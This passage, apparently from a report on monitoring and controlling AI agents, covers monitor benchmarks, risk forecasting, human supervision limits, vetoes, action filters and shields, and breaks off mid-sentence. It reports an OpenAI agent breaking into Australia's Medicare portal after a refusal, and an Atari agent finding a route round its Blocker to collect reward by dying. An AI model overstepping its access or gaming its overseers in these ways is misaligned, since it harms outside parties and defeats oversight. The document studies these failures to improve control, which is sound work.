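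Monitors generally did worse when they were allowed to reason before answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In the failures the researchers examined, models often judged each step separately or trusted a procedure because it looked official. These mistakes are natural when every step is defensible, but a monitor has to avoid them to be useful on this task.

The trajectories are short, invented descriptions, not records of real agent runs. Real runs may be easier to monitor because they leave clearer traces, such as the files an agent opens, or harder because a few relevant steps are scattered among hundreds of routine ones. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the monitors compare than of how often any of them would succeed in practice.

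### Treating a run as a Markov chain

A forecast can also be based on how often harm occurred in past runs that reached a similar point. A Markov chain represents each moment of a run as one of a few states, with a fixed probability for each move between them. Some are end states, which a run never leaves.

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails. In state A it has not opened a confidential file, and in state B it has. A run can end safely, or it can end in a violation if the agent sends confidential data to an outsider. The probabilities at each step are:

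| Current state | Stays | Moves to B | Finishes safely | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the chances that a run now in A or B will eventually end in a violation. From B, the agent violates at once with probability 0.3, or stays in B with probability 0.4 and faces the same chance again:

$$v_B = 0.3 + 0.4\,v_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_B = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

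From A, it can reach a violation only through B:

$$v_A = 0.5\,v_A + 0.2\,v_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_A = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.2.$$

Of 100 runs that start in A, 40 will reach B and 20 will end in a violation. An alarm that sounds when a run reaches B will precede all 20 violations, but it will also interrupt 20 runs that would have ended safely. On average, the violation comes 1.67 steps after the alarm. Sounding the alarm at the start of every run would give two more steps of warning on average, but it would interrupt 80 runs that would have ended safely.

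In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied this method to 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. They described each moment by the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules then assigned each moment one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, a run counts as violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data and used the network in a way it can't reverse. The monitor looks up how often runs on the same type of task and at the current risk level led to a violation within a few steps, and gives a warning if that probability is too high.

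On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and gave false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and gave false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

A much simpler rule would have matched those figures. Violations occurred in all 100 runs on research and communication and in 80 of 100 runs on data handling, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. Flagging every run in the first two categories before the agent did anything would have caught 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%), with false alarms in 20 of the 171 runs without them (12%). The monitor also receives the task category, so most of its success may come from knowing the category rather than from watching the agent.

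The labels are crude too. An agent that sends an email after opening sensitive data is labeled a violator regardless of what the email contains, even if the agent removed all personal details. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations in communication tasks, where the agent is often assigned to send something.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows because their chain has no end state for finishing safely. Deleting the safe endings from the email example and rescaling the other probabilities would make a violation certain there too. In the actual data, 171 runs stopped without a violation. They note that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and their monitor relies on forecasts over a few steps. But those forecasts also leave out the chance that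 the agent will finish first, so they may be too high near the end of a task.

Another problem is that the chain assumes the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there (the Markov assumption). Suppose that users mention confidentiality at the start of half of the runs that reach B, and that the agent goes on to commit a violation in 20% of those runs and 80% of the others. The chain would predict 50% for both groups, which matches the overall average but is 30 percentage points off for each group. Splitting B into two states would solve this, but someone has to know which part of the history matters and collect enough runs of each kind.

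The study's data reject the assumption (p < 0.001). Predictions of the next risk level were right 75.3% of the time when based on the current level alone, 81.6% when based on the last two levels and 83.6% when based on the last three. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler model because a version using the last two levels detected exactly the same share of violations. That choice is sensible for these tasks, but the equal detection rates may only reflect how much the task category already reveals. They give little reassurance about tasks where the same type of job sometimes ends well and sometimes badly, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

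### When forecasts fail to make agents safer

Forecasts can also come from a language model that acts as a world model and describes what a proposed action would lead to. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts improve agents' actions. They ran four agents in three ways: without forecasts, with forecasts that the agent could request and was free to ignore, and with a compulsory check that returned risky actions for revision. The table shows the results for digital office work, where the safety score measures how well an agent kept to limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

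| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional | Safety, compulsory | Completion, no forecast | Completion, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe. The compulsory check made all four safer, but GLM and Terra completed noticeably less of their work, and the agents and their forecasters processed about six times as much text.

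In a second environment, simulated household tasks, the compulsory check raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the share fell for the other three agents. Some of these differences may be chance. When forecasts were optional, Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% even though it never requested one, so the content of the forecasts can't have caused the drop. The drop in Qwen's safety score in office work is less likely to be chance, because the score also fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points with two other forecasting models.

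The forecasts were often unreliable. Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. Some models missed many of the risky actions but still had high overall accuracy, which is possible because most actions are harmless. In several models, the share of risky actions detected fell sharply beyond the first action. Forecasts are least needed for that first action, since an ordinary check of the proposed action may catch the problem.

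Agents also used the forecasts badly. In office work, they requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards. But the recorded rate at which these changes corrected an unsafe action was between 0% and 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing was irreversible. It received a risk score of zero and filed the report, and the evaluation then recorded a breach of an access rule.

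A household case shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow this, so it proposed pouring again. The forecasting model's output still identified the strip as live, but this time the risk score was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety test.

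Zhao and colleagues also changed the forecasts that Qwen received in the compulsory check. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that agents can become safer without using the content of the forecasts. But the check still used the original judgement of whether each action was risky, so this experiment shows only that the explanations added little to safety.

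Reversing the judgements as well is a stronger test, and it produced scores of 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for completion. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a rise in safety is evidence of good forecasting only if the agent still completes its tasks.

Even accurate information about the next step had limited value. Running Qwen's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and telling the agent what happened resulted in a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, because checking one action does not show what the agent will do with the result.

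### Early warnings and false alarms

Test sets such as PreAct-Bench contain a much higher share of harmful cases than a monitor would meet in practice. This makes precision, the share of warnings that are correct, higher on the test set than it would be in use. To correct for this, the PreAct-Bench paper recalculates precision for a population in which 8% of trajectories are unethical. That figure comes from the share of malicious requests in chatbot conversations, which the paper acknowledges is only a rough substitute for the rate at which agents misbehave.

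Correcting for the share of trajectories that are unethical reverses the ranking of two monitors. Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 and catches 86% of unethical trajectories, but if 8% of trajectories were unethical, only 35% of its warnings would be right. GPT-5.4 catches only 69% but gave no false alarms in the test.

Serious harm should be much rarer than 8%. Let $b$ be the share of runs that are heading for harm (the base rate), $s$ the share of these that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The chance that a warning is right is

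$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are heading for a harmful action, so $b = 0.001$. Gemma's results imply that $s$ is about 0.86 and $f$ about 0.14. The monitor would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 1,400 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 160 would be right. For half of the warnings to be right, $f$ would have to fall below 0.1%. To show that a monitor meets this standard, the company would need about 3,500 harmless runs without a single false alarm. PreAct-Bench is too small to show this, even for GPT-5.4, which raised no false alarms on it.

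Earlier warnings usually produce more false alarms, because they rest on less evidence. To catch the same 9 runs several steps sooner, the company might have to accept a false-alarm rate of 28% instead of 14%, or 1,400 more false alarms a day. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a risk score from an agent's activations after each part of a run. In one harmful run, the score was already above the threshold when the user made the request, before the agent had done anything. A warning at that point is as early as possible, but it rests on evidence that also appears in runs where the agent goes on to refuse.

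Monitors that check every step also have more chances to be wrong. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in 45% of harmless 60-step runs.

False alarms are less disruptive if an early warning only triggers a closer check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. If a second check in the example with 10,000 runs dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct warnings, about 14 false alarms and 8 correct warnings would remain each day, few enough for people to examine.

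That calculation holds only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both treat every email an agent sends after opening a customer file as a leak, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms. The second check also never examines the runs that the first one passed, so the first has to be sensitive enough to flag nearly all harmful runs, and the company has to accept many brief interruptions of harmless ones.

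## What human supervisors can and cannot follow

A monitor's warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Supervision is a loop of four steps: a person notices that something may be wrong, works out what the agent is doing, decides whether to interfere, and stops or corrects the agent. The person has to finish all four before the harm is done. This is Wiener's argument about feedback, with the decision counted as a separate step.

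### The workload of one reviewer

Suppose an office agent takes 30 actions a minute and a monitor flags 2% of them for review. That makes 36 reviews an hour. At two minutes each, they take 72 minutes, which is more than one person can do in an hour. If the agent keeps working during reviews, 48 reviews will be waiting after eight hours, and the latest will wait more than an hour and a half. If the agent instead pauses for every review, it will work for only about 27 minutes of each hour.

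Cutting the flags to 1.5% reduces the work to 54 minutes per hour, but delays remain because flags come in clusters. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho D}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $D$ is the length of a review and $\rho$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With $D = 2$ minutes and $\rho = 0.9$, the wait is nine minutes. By the end of the review the agent will have taken about 330 further actions. At a flag rate of 1%, $\rho$ falls to 0.6 and the wait to a minute and a half, so a supervisor who must respond quickly needs to be idle for much of the day.

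Two minutes is also a guess. It may be plenty for a harmless email, but it is very little for a run of several hundred steps that each look harmless.

### When events outrun the supervisor

Financial markets provide two well-documented cases of software acting faster than people could follow. People had written the programs' rules, so learning played no part in what went wrong.

On 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how high-frequency traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the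 volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The disruption spread to individual shares and funds, and within 20 minutes more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels.

The fall in the futures ended after the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Nobody could have understood the situation in that time, but prices stabilised when trading resumed. Such a pause requires little prediction, because the exchange has to know beforehand what kind of price movement is dangerous, but not which program will cause it or why. The system must also be safe to stop, as a market usually is, unlike a car in the fast lane.

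Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had more time but did worse, losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's October 2013 order traces the loss to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, customer orders meant for the new code activated a function no longer in use that kept trading without registering that the orders had already been filled. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

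An internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails mentioning the disused function before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff noticed a problem but did not understand it. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the disused function there too. A supervisor who acts quickly on a wrong diagnosis can therefore do more damage than one who waits.

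Slowing the agent gives people more time for every step of the loop. At 15 actions a minute instead of 30, the original 72 minutes of review would fall to 36. People don't have to foresee the agent's strategy to slow it, but this approach assumes that conditions won't change too much during the delay. Slowing an agent that edits documents carries little risk, but an agent that makes trades or defends a network against attack may fail because it is slow.

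### Attention and approval habits

People are poor at watching for rare events, even at a comfortable speed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. These people missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Supervisors may therefore watch a dependable agent less closely and miss its failures.

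Users of coding agents show something similar. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably safe and an attentive user would approve them too.

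A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), according to Anthropic figures relayed on the blog of Hyrax, a software company. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains the decline, but even fresh testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so they either weren't reading the commands or couldn't tell that they were dangerous.

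Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands in place of the user. According to Hyrax, it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall during a session. Anthropic also reports that teams and businesses using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the difference from human review is too large to dismiss for that reason.

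The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. Delegation assumes that the software can recognise dangerous actions even when the agent reaches them by an unfamiliar strategy. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to judge a run that the software has repeatedly blocked.

Supervisors can also approve plans instead of individual steps. Hyrax reports a rejection rate of 39% for plans and 3% for individual prompts. People probably read plans more carefully, though many of the rejections must concern the software's design rather than its safety. Reviewing one plan also takes much less time than reviewing dozens of commands. But the approval is useful only if the agent's later actions follow from the plan. A plan to collect figures from a website may not mention what the agent will do if the website refuses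 access.

Experienced users seem to adopt a third arrangement, in which they let the agent run and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with at least 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more often on complex tasks and when something seemed unusual.

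Interrupting an agent may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but the rates don't show whether the interruptions came in time or were related to safety. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Interrupting works only if the user can see the problem before it causes harm, which is less likely in long runs. The median turn (the work between user messages) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

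Supervisors can also save their attention for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. When Claude Code reviews a proposed code change on his behalf, he goes back to approving each step because the work affects other teams. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, similarly recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

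If only one flag in ten in the office example concerned an irreversible action, the reviewer would have between three and four flags an hour and could spend ten minutes on each. This saving depends on someone knowing beforehand which actions are irreversible. Deleting the only copy of a database is easy to identify, but actions that are harmful only in combination, such as the millions of ordinary trades that Knight made, are harder.

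### Predicting machines and predicting people

An attentive supervisor must also judge whether the agent's actions will end well. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people make this judgement about an AI and about another person. In the study, 119 students each played 30 practice rounds of a game in which the player uses a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of recorded landing attempts and predicted whether each would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but got no feedback between them.

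The researchers trained the AI by reinforcement learning and chose recordings in which it succeeded as often as the human pilot. People tended to steady the craft above the centre and then descend, whereas the AI tended to fly outside the flags and slide along the ground into the gap. The AI learned this strategy by being trained to land successfully, without anyone designing it.

The table shows the percentage of landings that students predicted correctly.

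| What the students knew | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was flying | 61.6 | 69.8 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Not who was flying | 58.6 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Overall, the students judged 59% of the AI's landings correctly and did about nine percentage points better on the human's. The gap was similar whether or not they knew who was flying, so the AI's flying style probably caused it, rather than the students' attitude towards machines. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, someone who always answered "success" would have done as well as the students did on the AI's landings.

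The figures for failures matter more for control. Suppose a supervisor knows that the AI is flying, predicts outcomes as accurately as the students did, and aborts every landing that looks likely to fail. In 100 landings, this would stop about 22 of the 40 failures and 23 of the 60 successes.

The students also didn't notice that they predicted the human better than the AI. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for both. Their estimates for the AI were close to the truth, so they were not generally overconfident about it. But people who see no difference between the two have no reason to take extra precautions with the AI.

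Training supervisors to do the task themselves may not help. Students whose own success rate was ten percentage points higher believed that about two percentage points more of their predictions were right, but their predictions were no more accurate. The students were mostly beginners, and the majority never landed the craft, so the result is weak evidence about experts. Real supervisors would also learn from seeing how runs end. The comparison is good evidence that a human-level machine can be harder to predict than a person, but it involves only one AI in one game, so it doesn't show that all such machines are.

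Explanations are another possible remedy, but they may improve users' confidence more than their ability to predict the system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels to its users. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The researchers then used it in a study of 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. They varied whether the program explained its answers and how random the answers were.

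Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how often people predicted it correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. Still, people who rated the program as more predictable tended to predict it better, while greater trust was associated with less accurate predictions.

Classifying texts is much simpler than running an agent, but the randomness result is worrying for agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. A supervisor might feel they know such an agent well after watching a few successful runs. Having supervisors write down what they expect an agent to do, then comparing this with what it does, would be safer than asking them whether they understand it.

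### A veto during training

A supervisor who can veto an agent's actions doesn't need to predict them, because the agent proposes each action and waits for a judgement. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a veto that works with any learning agent. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid that contains lava pits. If it tries to step into one, the supervisor blocks the move and gives the agent a large penalty, which makes it less likely to try again.

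They also show how much a supervisor needs to know. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The supervisor has an estimate, $Q_H(s,a)$, which is never wrong by more than $\beta$, and permits only actions that satisfy

$$Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta.$$

This rule never blocks the best action. At worst, the supervisor underrates it by $\beta$ and overrates another by $\beta$, which puts the best action $2\beta$ behind, exactly at the limit. A permitted action can be up to $4\beta$ worse than the best, because the rule allows a difference of $2\beta$ between the estimates and each estimate may be wrong by $\beta$.

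That guarantee applies to each action separately. Abel and colleagues also state it for the agent's total future reward, but this doesn't follow because losses can accumulate. If each later reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, an agent that loses $4\beta$ at every step loses $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $400\beta$. So even a well-informed supervisor who judges one action at a time can permit a long series of small losses.

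A supervisor with a veto needs to know the consequences of an action rather than understand the agent. This works well when the hazard is a visible lava pit, but less well when the consequences depend on what the agent does next. Abel and colleagues give the example of a fast car, which a supervisor must stop well before it reaches the obstacle.

In their experiments a program did the blocking, because a person would have slowed the training too much. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used real people. Two of the researchers watched agents learn slowed-down versions of three Atari games and blocked every action that would lead to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. In *Pong*, for example, the agent's paddle was not allowed near the bottom of the screen. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate their decisions took over as the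 "Blocker", and the game ran at normal speed.

In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe. The overseers needed no skill at the games because a last-moment correction could prevent any of the catastrophes.

*Road Runner* was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of that level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not intervene. The death rate rose almost to that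 of an agent without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. The early success had been misleading because the agent kept learning after people stopped watching, and a reward for dying made it likely to find any deadly actions the Blocker failed to stop.

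The human time needed is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one (not the reviewer's busy share, as above), and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues measured $t = 0.8$ seconds, $\rho = 166$ and $N = 120$, which gives about 4.4 hours.

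Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of watching round the clock, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way, because the supervisor sees fewer of the events that the Blocker must learn to recognise. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that supervision would take at least a year.

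The researchers could not save this effort by removing the Blocker once the agent had learned. In *Pong*, a trained agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers made the agent deterministic and switched off its learning. The agent probably forgot how bad catastrophes were after a long time without any. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on past good behaviour while training continues.

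Saunders and colleagues suggested calling on people only when an agent approaches unfamiliar situations, but the software that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Robot trainers have since tried related approaches, some of which use novelty and risk to decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that people using such methods generally still have to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction. Its own method gives those jobs to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a backstop. If the second agent usually succeeds, the person behind it must watch for rare failures of a reliable system, as people did in the vigilance experiments.

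### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody in the Australian government knew until September. A minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them as a timeline.

Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It discovered that the server would run commands submitted through the portal's public pages, with no account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved public and non-public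 data. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the breach to 18 July, but *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) agrees that it happened in June.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed a warning 29 days later to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours after that and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to ABC News, the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, more than three months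 after the breach.

The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". If the agent had copied patient records in that hour, no one could have made them confidential again in September. Most of the delay came from the volume of runs OpenAI had to search, its slowness to report, and the fact that Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves, not from human reaction times.

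Requiring a human to approve the plan would probably not have prevented the breach, because research on medical spending is a reasonable task and the agent broke in only after a refusal. Requiring approval for irreversible actions might have worked, but only if the reviewer had recognised that a request to a public website was an intrusion. Slowing the agent would have helped only if someone had been watching. Software that checked each command during the run could have helped at any hour, if it could distinguish a database query from an attack.

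Australia's cyber-security agency published advice on supervising agents on 24 July, five weeks after the breach and nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's email. ASD (2026) recommends live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt agents. Services Australia could not have applied that advice to this agent, which ran on another company's systems.

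## Blocking unsafe actions from outside the agent

An action filter is software that checks each action an agent proposes and allows, replaces or refuses it before it takes effect. It can work at the agent's speed and at any hour. It does not need to predict the agent's strategy. A filter that stops the cleaning robot from driving down the stairs works equally well whether the robot is chasing dust or has a faulty sensor. However, the filter's designers must know which actions lead to the harm they want to prevent.

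### Taking an action away

The simplest filter removes an action altogether. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The agent held the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had thought impossible, partly by using auxiliary coils meant for a different purpose. This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that it might break and asked the researchers not to use the strategy again. The researchers removed the auxiliary coils from the agent's action space, the set of actions it can choose from, and retrained it. The new agent controlled the plasma without straining the machine.

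Nobody had to predict the second agent's strategy, because it could not use those coils. But the physicists knew what to forbid only after the first agent had strained the machine. A human engineer would have avoided using the coils that way without being told, which is probably why nobody had written the rule down.

The fix also left the agent able to do its job, which didn't require the auxiliary coils. The cleaning robot needs its wheels, so its filter has to permit driving in some situations and forbid it in others.

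### From proposal to execution

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes a general loop for such decisions. Suppose the robot's policy proposes to cross a landing at full speed. A world model predicts the next ten steps, and a verifier compares the prediction with the safety rules. If the action would break a hard rule, the verifier replaces it with a safe one, such as driving slowly. If the verifier is uncertain, a person decides. Otherwise the robot goes ahead. The replacement step is

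$$a^{\text{exec}} = \Pi_{\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left(a^{\text{prop}}\right),$$

where $\Pi$ picks the action closest to the proposal from the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of actions that are safe in state $s$.

The system logs both the proposed and the executed action. Repeated unsafe proposals from a policy are a warning sign even if the filter catches them all. Under Bista's sample deployment checklist, a system fails if its filter intervenes more than 10% of the time.

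Requiring human approval is useful only if approval is rarely needed, because reviewers quickly fall behind. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a method called KnowNo that works out which candidate actions are plausible and asks a human for help only if there is more than one. This saves reviewers' attention, but if the only action the robot finds plausible is wrong, it will not ask for help.

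Language-model agents can use the same loop. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes WAC, a system in which a world model simulates each action the agent is considering and a judge gives each a confidence score. If every score is too low, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. On a set of web tasks, this worked better than only ranking the actions.

Designers must also choose which actions to check. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) checks every action that changes something, even if it is reversible in principle, because there may be no way to undo it in practice. It skips actions that only read, such as taking a screenshot, because they can't corrupt anything. That makes sense for protecting files but not secrets. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's portal did little there except read.

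Designers also choose how strict to make the filter. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) scores a filter with two numbers. Applicability is the share of all proposed actions that the filter admits and that turn out correct. Safety is one minus the share of admitted actions that take effect but do something other than intended. If a filter admits 80 of 100 proposed edits, and 4 of those make the wrong change while the rest are correct, its applicability is 0.76 and its safety is 0.95. A stricter filter that admits 50 edits, 1 of them wrong, scores 0.49 and 0.98. Designers set a minimum for safety and then choose the setting with the highest applicability that meets it. The paper's filter checks only whether an action can be carried out validly and unambiguously as written, so a clear instruction to delete the wrong file would pass.

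### Shields

A shield is a filter that engineers compute in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) derives one from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic, so it can cover a sequence of events. For example, it can require that a valve, once open, stay open for three seconds. The model can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

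The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move available. Let $W_0$ be the set of states that do not break the rule. Then repeat

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

until the set stops shrinking. From any state in the final set $W$, the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in $W$.

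Suppose the robot approaches a staircase across a tiled landing. At each step it can raise its speed by one tile per step, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves that many tiles. It has five tiles left and a speed of 2. If it sped up to 3, it would still be on the landing, with two tiles left. But even if it then braked as hard as it could, it would move two tiles in the next step and one in the step after, which would take it over the edge. The computation removes the state with two tiles left and a speed of 3 in its second round, so the shield forbids speeding up. The shield allows the robot to keep its speed, because it would then have three tiles left and need only one to stop.

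When other people are around, their actions are part of the environment, and the shield depends on what the model assumes they might do. If the model assumes that the owner might pour acidic descaler into the sink at any moment, bleach in the sink could always produce gas, so the shield never lets the robot pour bleach there. If the model assumes that the owner is out, the shield lets the robot pour bleach into an empty sink. Both shields are correct for their models, but the first leaves the sink dirty, and the second doesn't prevent gas from forming if the owner comes home early and pours in descaler.

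Engineers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects only unsafe choices. Both versions work during training and in use, regardless of how the agent learns. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the safety rule and the simplified model, so engineers can reduce it by leaving out details that don't affect safety. They still have to divide the world into a manageable number of states, which is awkward for continuous motion.

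### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids that division. It is a smooth function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is at least 0 when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every safe state at least one available control input $u$ satisfies

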